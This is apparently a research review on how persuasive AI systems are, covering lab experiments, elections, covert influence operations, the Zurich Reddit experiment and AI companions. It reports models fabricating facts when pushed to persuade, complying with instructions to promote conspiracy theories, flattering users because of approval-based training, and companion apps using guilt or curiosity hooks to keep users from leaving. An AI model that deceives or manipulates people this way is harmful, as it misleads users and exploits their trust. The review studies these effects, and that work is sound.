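Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI had sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation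 in how persuasive they were.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from the quantity of information it can deliver, though it doesn't explain why quantity helps. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, the last of these looks more like manipulation than rational persuasion, since it exploits a mental shortcut. The researchers who ran the experiment therefore can't tell how much of the effect was rational.

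Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were very poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The fourth study gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Linch objects that calling the AI three times as effective overstates the result, because a choice about fractions of a pound may not resemble a real decision to donate. This objection seems right, since people may give more freely from a small windfall than from their savings, and the ratio could be quite different for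 a monthly direct debit.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, though it is impressive that a quarter of an hour of text still had any effect after so long. When the donation participants received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

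### What makes a model more persuasive?

Most of what researchers know about why AI systems persuade comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an AI Security Institute study of 19 models and about 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to estimate how much each contributed. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have left much sooner without losing their fee.

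| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion-trained model, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for models from leading developers | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The estimate for computing power implies that models become only gradually more persuasive as they get bigger. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text, can matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

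The researchers also tried to train models directly for persuasion. Copying the style of successful conversations made no clear difference. Adding a second model, trained on some 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view, did increase persuasion. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This raised the effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a good laptop from about 6 points to about 9. That matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, so a threshold that applied only to the largest models would not cover a small model with the same persuasive effect.

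The researchers tested eight instructions for the model, several of them taken from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

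Accuracy suffered, however. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62% when it was told to argue with information, compared with 78% under the other instructions. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the researcher David Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth, and telling one model to fabricate evidence didn't make it any more persuasive.

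When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Developers who made a system as persuasive as possible would probably also make it rather unreliable, even if they didn't intend to.

### Voters in three countries

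People tend to hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar policy. Lin and colleagues tested how firm those views are in a study of about 2,300 American, 1,500 Canadian and 2,100 Polish voters, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly matched each participant with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots were instructed to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

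In the United States, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. According to Waldron, the first effect was roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten people in those two countries said they had changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The American result may be smaller because so many voters had already made up their minds about both candidates.

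A similar test in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Few voters probably had settled views on the subject, and the effects reached double figures. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later.

The chatbots again persuaded mostly with facts. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, and the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more false ones, despite the instruction to stick to the facts. Telling chatbots to be truthful therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be equally truthful for both sides in an election.

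### Why earlier studies found a draw

A year or so ago, the available research suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point.

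The age and format of the studies explain much of this. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the twelve estimates are for a single written message instead of a conversation, and in five of those seven the message was under 200 words and written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A human with enough time can also write 200 good words, so this format removes the advantage that was decisive against the debaters. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

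This can't be the whole explanation, because the other five estimates came from conversations, and Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats when they analyzed format alone. When they analyzed format, model and topic together, single messages were clearly less persuasive. But the same analysis also rated GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and probably means that twelve estimates were too few to support it. The studies also varied so much that the average of zero doesn't describe them well. It is better to treat this average as a result about older models and short texts than as evidence against the newer experiments.

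### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) did the most to start this line of research. Psychologists had generally found conspiracy believers very hard to persuade, and one explanation was that the beliefs met emotional needs that evidence couldn't address. The researchers suspected that nobody had offered believers good enough evidence. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

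According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the assessed claims to be true. Costello and colleagues issued a correction in September 2026 that slightly lowered the number of people in the main analyses, to 2,044, but the reduction of about 20% stands. Later work found that the arguments also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

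The same method could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, changed belief by almost the same amount in both directions. Participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

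When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by only 4.6 points, but it lowered belief about as well as it did without that instruction. A conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracies and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Google's, xAI's and Anthropic's models of the same period complied in the great majority of cases and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

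These results show that developers can make a model much worse at spreading falsehoods without making it less persuasive in general. But the protection is incomplete. The truthful GPT-4o still raised belief a little by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who examined each statement would find little to object to, so this is a small, real example of the difficulty that Binder's persuader raises.

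### Does it help to know the person?

A common fear about AI persuasion is that a system will study each person's data and find the argument to which that person is most vulnerable. The evidence for this is surprisingly weak. In their 2025 study Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, including training on people's age, politics and stated reasons for their views. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. (They found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the larger British study.)

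Other studies are more favourable to tailoring. In Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the model debated people with and without personal information about them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can do better than generic ones. But it also cites large studies that found little benefit over a good generic instruction. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse, so errors in tailoring may cancel out some of its benefit.

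The disagreement is partly about what counts as personalisation. These experiments mostly test whether giving the model a profile in advance helps. But in a conversation, a person's replies also give any chatbot information about their views, and Costello and colleagues' model responded to each believer's own reasons. A profile may therefore add little because the conversation already supplies the most useful information. A few labels such as age and party may also be too crude, and months of private messages might help much more, but no experiment here has tested that.

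### Is persuasion a separate ability?

In most of these experiments, detailed knowledge of the individual hardly mattered, and psychological technique mattered less than supplying facts. The most persuasive systems did roughly what a good research assistant does, recalling a lot of relevant material, organising it in support of a conclusion and writing it up very quickly. This fits poorly with much of the case for a separate tier, which treats persuasion as something special, and with Kumar and Garrabrant's view that the danger lay in what a system knows about people.

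A model uses those same general abilities for environment-directed work. A coding agent also has to recall how thousands of software functions behave, pick the relevant ones and write a long program quickly. If developers make a model faster and more knowledgeable so that it programs better, they will probably make it more persuasive too, even if they don't mean to. The mind/environment axis would then separate two uses of largely the same skills, and developers couldn't safely assume that progress in one leaves the other unchanged.

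But developers can increase a model's persuasiveness without increasing its general ability. The two similar-sized versions of GPT-4o differed considerably in persuasiveness, and a persuasion-trained model raised a small Llama to the level of a much larger system. Persuasion also requires less accuracy than capabilities that don't act directly on human minds. An argument that relies on an invented statistic may still persuade people, whereas a program that relies on a nonexistent function will fail when someone runs it. Tests of a model's knowledge would therefore be a poor substitute for tests of its persuasiveness.

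The advantage of using facts may also be limited to changing opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. For example, the instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine every technique, including emotional appeals and small initial commitments.

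One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already supported it and needed prompting to sign. Campaigners often care more about getting supporters to act. So the claim that persuasion depends on general knowledge is well supported for policy opinions but much less so for actions. Even for actions, though, every technique worked, and the differences between them were fairly small.

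### What a paid conversation leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from brief conversations between strangers about a single subject. The main experiments don't test whether a system becomes more persuasive over months of friendly contact, or whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. They also measure capability and provide little evidence about propensity, since the models were instructed to persuade. Researchers can ethically study only low-stakes behaviour, such as giving away a few pence or signing a petition, and extrapolating from this to large donations, let alone violence, would be a mistake.

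The restriction to text may matter less. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI also shift opinions, by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to 5. But a human persuader may gain more from speech than an AI does, especially face to face, so AI's lead over debaters and canvassers applies only to typed conversation. The lead also applies only to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or doctor may persuade by text far better than a canvasser the recipient has never met.

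Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. A voter who has talked to a chatbot for one candidate will see advertisements for the other and argue with relatives, and some people will attack the chatbot itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that such attacks could work, because a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. Competition could instead give one side an advantage if its system were much better, but a study with a single persuader can't measure either effect.

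Researchers also paid these participants to take part, which guaranteed the chatbot an audience that, as Kalla stresses, it can't compel in ordinary use.

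## Does AI persuasion have large effects outside experiments?

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and on social media, and concluded in November 2026 that the persuasive power researchers measure in experiments hasn't carried over to the outside world. If AI systems can out-persuade champion debaters, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use them, some sign of it should be visible by now.

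### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the AI messages had been effective, polls would have underestimated Republicans instead, because they would have missed part of a late swing towards them.

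This is weak evidence about the systems in the experiments. An AI-generated advertisement is just a cheaper advertisement, and it can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. The polling argument is also fairly weak. Polls would already include anyone whom the advertisements won over early, so only persuasion in the last days could cause a polling error. Many other things also move voters in a year when one party does so badly.

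Text-message chatbots are a fairer test of AI persuasion outside experiments. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns tried them in 2026. Staff give a language model approved material and instructions, and it can hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

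These figures show only that few people listened to the chatbots, not that the chatbots argued badly. Some campaigns also mainly wanted to find out what voters cared about, not to change their minds. But the reluctance to talk seems to be general. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

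Tadepalli's evidence from social media is more anecdotal. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed a reader's mind on the subject. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the posts changed readers' minds.

### Why an audience is hard to get

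Simon accepts that AI systems are persuasive and calls this the "easy" part. Simon considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli adds that a chatbot in an experiment has two advantages over a door-to-door canvasser: volunteers probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source by default.

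Outside experiments, three obstacles would each reduce the effect of AI persuasion, even if the model argued just as well. A persuader with an interesting message still needs a way to reach people, such as a list of phone numbers or a product they already use, and whoever controls that channel can refuse. A voter who knows that a campaign runs the chatbot has a good reason to distrust it. The other side can also reply afterwards.

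LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports a warning from the researchers who ran the large British experiments. They found AI most persuasive when people stay with a long, information-dense argument, and that may be the hardest thing to arrange in the real world.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, notes that the same research found traditional methods easier to scale up. The saving is useful, but it does little for a campaign that can't find more people willing to talk.

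A company whose assistant people already use every day is in a different position, because its users come to it with questions. The Chinese commentary warns that if AI becomes the only way people search, shop and get political information, even small effects could give its owner great power. Kalla's eight-week experiment is the best evidence on this, and the covert arguments in it had very little effect.

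### From 10 points to almost nothing

An example shows how quickly these obstacles add up. Suppose that, a month before an election, a campaign has a chatbot text one million voters. The example starts with an average effect of around 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is Simon's figure for the British experiments.

| Step | Figure used | Basis | Average effect across the million voters (points) |
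|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the full conversation | 10 points | Measured in experiments | 10 |
| Only some voters reply | 1.7% | Reported by one campaign | 0.17 |
| Only some of those talk for long enough | 50% | Assumption | 0.085 |
| The effect fades by election day | One third remains | Assumption, based on the study of American voters | 0.028 |
| Opposing messages cancel part of it | Half remains | Assumption | 0.014 |

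It is also an assumption that the first two figures apply to this campaign. For example, the voters who reply may already support the candidate, which would leave less room for their support to grow.

The result is about 700 times smaller than the experimental effect. In all, 8,500 people have the full conversation, and on election day they are still 1.7 points more favourable on average than before. Assuming also that each point is worth one extra vote per 100 people, the campaign gains about 140 votes. The discount for opposing messages may be too large, because the voters in the American study were hearing from both sides while the effect faded, so part of the discount may be counted twice. Without it, the gain is about 280 votes, which could decide only an extremely close race.

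Voters who never reply account for by far the largest reduction. If every voter replied and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 140 votes to about 8,300. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would raise it only to 280.

### Linch's estimate of current systems

Linch describes the gap as a difference in skill. Linch's rough scale has four levels: the median person, the median professional (such as a salesperson making sales), the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. In October 2026, Linch guessed that current systems were between the median person and the median professional. In a later essay, Linch rated them higher for laboratory settings, between professionals and the best humans.

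Linch gives more weight to a general impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, which are few and contrived. One reason is that, as far as Linch can tell, people in persuasion-heavy jobs have taken up AI at about the normal rate for white-collar work. Software engineers took it up much faster, and Linch would expect similarly fast uptake in sales or marketing if AI systems already matched professionals at many of the tasks.

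This is reasonable evidence, but slow adoption can have other causes. A programmer can run code and see within minutes whether it works, while a marketing department may wait months to learn whether a campaign worked, and even then may not know why. A company might also worry that customers would resent a machine that tried to win their trust. So software could be the exception, and normal uptake in sales wouldn't show that the systems are mediocre.

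The two ratings also cover different abilities. The experiments mostly measure attitude change in one typed conversation, while Linch's real-world rating includes long relationships, tricking people into granting access, and building movements. An AI system could be better than any debater at changing attitudes in a conversation and still be worse than an average organiser at building a movement. In that case, some of the gap would come from skills that current systems lack, and better access to an audience wouldn't close that part.

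### What propagandists have achieved with ChatGPT

Governments that run covert propaganda have strong motives to use persuasive AI and few scruples about doing so. OpenAI publishes reports on the campaigns it catches using ChatGPT, and rates how far each one spread using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Tadepalli relies on the first of these reports, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from 2024. None of the five campaigns it covers scored above 2, which means they posted on several platforms but never spread into a genuine community. In many of them, the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

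Some later campaigns did no better. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts of Chinese origin that tried to exploit American worries about data centres, and found no evidence that their content had spread meaningfully beyond their own network. CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2, and points out that OpenAI isn't neutral on data centres, since it wants to build them.

The evidence changed in October 2026 with OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers one Russian campaign and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a sham research institute in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the institute's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake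 leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one of the operators' fakes. The operators say they wrote to schools in Peru in May 2026 from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose name stirs up old tensions between Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign 5, its first rating at that level.

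So propaganda campaigns involving ChatGPT no longer always fail. But AI persuasion seems to have contributed little to this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, in which they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign material. The message to the schools relied on a forged sender, a technique that long predates language models.

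The Iranian campaign is a better example of AI persuasion. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. It rated the articles 4. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies and which OpenAI rated 2.

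The two ratings probably differ more because of the audience than because of the writing. Editors read pitches as part of their job, so the operators already had their attention, and each editor who accepted a pitch gave them access to the outlet's readers. Across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed, OpenAI has also found that those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

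The AI Security Institute mentions another case, in which state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies whose recruiters were already looking for applicants. The institute cautions that reports like these don't show how effective the AI's influence was. The Breakout Scale has the same limitation. It tracks how far material travels, not what readers believe afterwards, so an article that thousands of people read and nobody believed would still count as a success.

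### The covert experiment on Reddit

The strongest field evidence that AI can change minds comes from an unethical experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI-powered accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for its own tests. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award to commenters who have changed or seriously challenged their view, or about one for every 13 comments. iAfrica reports that, according to a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

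Linch puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's test, where paid raters judged written arguments, the same kind of model did considerably worse. The AI therefore seems to have been more persuasive outside the laboratory, the opposite of what Tadepalli found in politics.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts used invented identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only after it ended. A university ethics committee had approved it, and according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*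 (2025), the university stood by that approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that after Reddit threatened legal action, the university promised stricter reviews and said the researchers would not publish their results.

These failings also make the result harder to use. Without a published paper, other researchers can't properly check how the team chose the discussions or compared the AI with human users. The invented identities make it unclear what persuaded people. Someone might concede to a supposed assault survivor out of sympathy or respect for their experience, and a human who told the same lie might have done just as well. A delta is also only a public gesture at the end of a discussion, so it doesn't show what the person believed a month later.

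Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. That is true of what an unscrupulous operator could achieve on such a forum, but it doesn't help much in judging how well AI systems argue or how they would do elsewhere. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the accounts didn't have to get people to listen, which was the obstacle that stopped the campaign chatbots. On this reading, the Reddit and midterm results are compatible, and both suggest that AI systems persuade well once somebody is willing to listen.

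### Capability, reach and undetected influence

If this is right, risk tiers based only on capability would often overstate or understate the danger. They could require strict safeguards for a very persuasive model with no audience, and none for a weaker model inside an assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult. Limits on who can send automated messages, or on secret instructions to an assistant, might prevent more harm than withholding the more persuasive model.

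Capability still matters, because a model's reach can change much faster than its capability. A company can put an existing model into a popular product overnight, and if the model's weights are public, anyone can use it for a campaign that its developer never sees. Laboratory results are perhaps most useful as a warning of what could happen if a model reached a large audience.

A more serious objection to the sceptics is that successful covert influence would be hard to tell apart from no influence. According to the researchers' draft, no forum user raised a concern during the four months of the Zurich experiment that AI might have written the comments. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, which may well be the careless ones, and it can't see what propagandists do with other companies' models. A list of failed campaigns is therefore weak evidence that there are no successful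 ones.

The lack of an observed effect is stronger evidence against a large shift in public opinion than against a small one. If AI had moved a national electorate by 10 or 15 points, pollsters and parties would almost certainly have noticed, even if they couldn't identify the cause. A one-point shift would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error, such as the four-point miss in 2026. And if AI persuaded a few dozen editors, recruiters or officials, no opinion poll would detect it, however large the effect on each of them.

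## What do AI companions do to the people who use them?

AI companions find an audience much more easily than the campaign chatbots of 2026, which few voters wanted to talk to, because people go to them for company and often return the next day. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. In the United States, 27% of adults who go online make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

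### How a companion differs from a persuader

An AI companion succeeds commercially when people keep coming back, even if it never tries to change their minds as a persuader would. A political campaign might want ten minutes of a voter's time, but a companion company profits from users who stay for years. Its revenue comes from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow with use.

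People also spend much longer with AI companions than participants spend with a chatbot in a persuasion experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. Chatbots also tend to mirror the emotional tone of a user's messages, offering sympathy to someone who is upset and enthusiasm to someone who is excited. Human friends may do this too, but they get tired and sometimes disagree.

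Many companions remember earlier conversations. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, giving a model access to past chats mostly had no effect on how people felt about it, even though they clearly noticed the memory. People also found friendly models with no memory more personalised than unfriendly ones, so a warm manner may create much of the impression of being known.

### How training on approval leads to flattery

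A chatbot can become a flatterer without anyone wanting it to. Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval, which can produce flattery in a few steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model that predicts which replies people will pick.
3. They adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with this predictor.
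4. If people somewhat prefer replies that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score whether or not it is deserved.
5. Users enjoy the resulting chatbot and talk to it more, so the company has little reason to change it.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she will stop speaking to her sister, who forgot her birthday. One reply praises her for standing up for herself, and another asks whether the sister might have had a bad week. If raters pick the praise 55% of the time, a predictor trained on their choices learns to score it slightly higher. If developers then train the chatbot hard enough to maximise that score, it could offer praise nearly every time, even though the raters only slightly preferred it.

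Dependence can develop in the same way. The raters judge a reply or a short conversation and never learn whether the woman now takes every quarrel to the chatbot instead of to her friends. Training on their ratings therefore cannot penalize dependence.

Good evidence supports the fourth step. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

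Short tests also overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues rated friendly models 11 points more engaging than cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The researchers also scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior toward users had increased steadily. Training on short-term approval would produce this trend, although companies may also have chosen a warmer style deliberately.

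In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), twelve participants worried that AI systems tell people what they want to hear, and one called the instant, judgement-free feedback "sort of addicting".

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Flattery might make people stay longer by accident, but some companion apps also discourage them from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat with a companion for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

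In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative on average. In these replies, the companions asked why the user was leaving so soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or claimed to need the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.

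This audit can't show whether the companies planned such replies. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will object when the user leaves. The replies could also have come from training on approval or engagement. But they appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4-based companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six scripted replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

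| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a calm day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the person | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab their arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell them | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while other replies made some of them angry enough to write back and object. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person answered politely, as if to spare Jessie's feelings.

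Even the most effective reply kept people only about 82 seconds longer than the ordinary goodbye. On its own, that delay is hardly the significant harm that the EU's ban on manipulative techniques requires. The effect might add up over hundreds of goodbyes, or people might learn to ignore the tactics. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so they could also hurt the companies that use them.

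### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab together ran the best-known trial of longer use. Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from the 981 who finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

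On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Both changes were tiny (regression coefficients of −0.02), and the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain them.

The random assignments had small, mixed effects. For the same daily use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who typed on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot. But they also used it longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on a topic of their choice, but less dependent on the chatbot.

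Time spent with the chatbot was a more consistent predictor. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and had more trouble controlling their use. The coefficient was largest for dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. This result gave the most support to the idea that companions do harm, but the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, so someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

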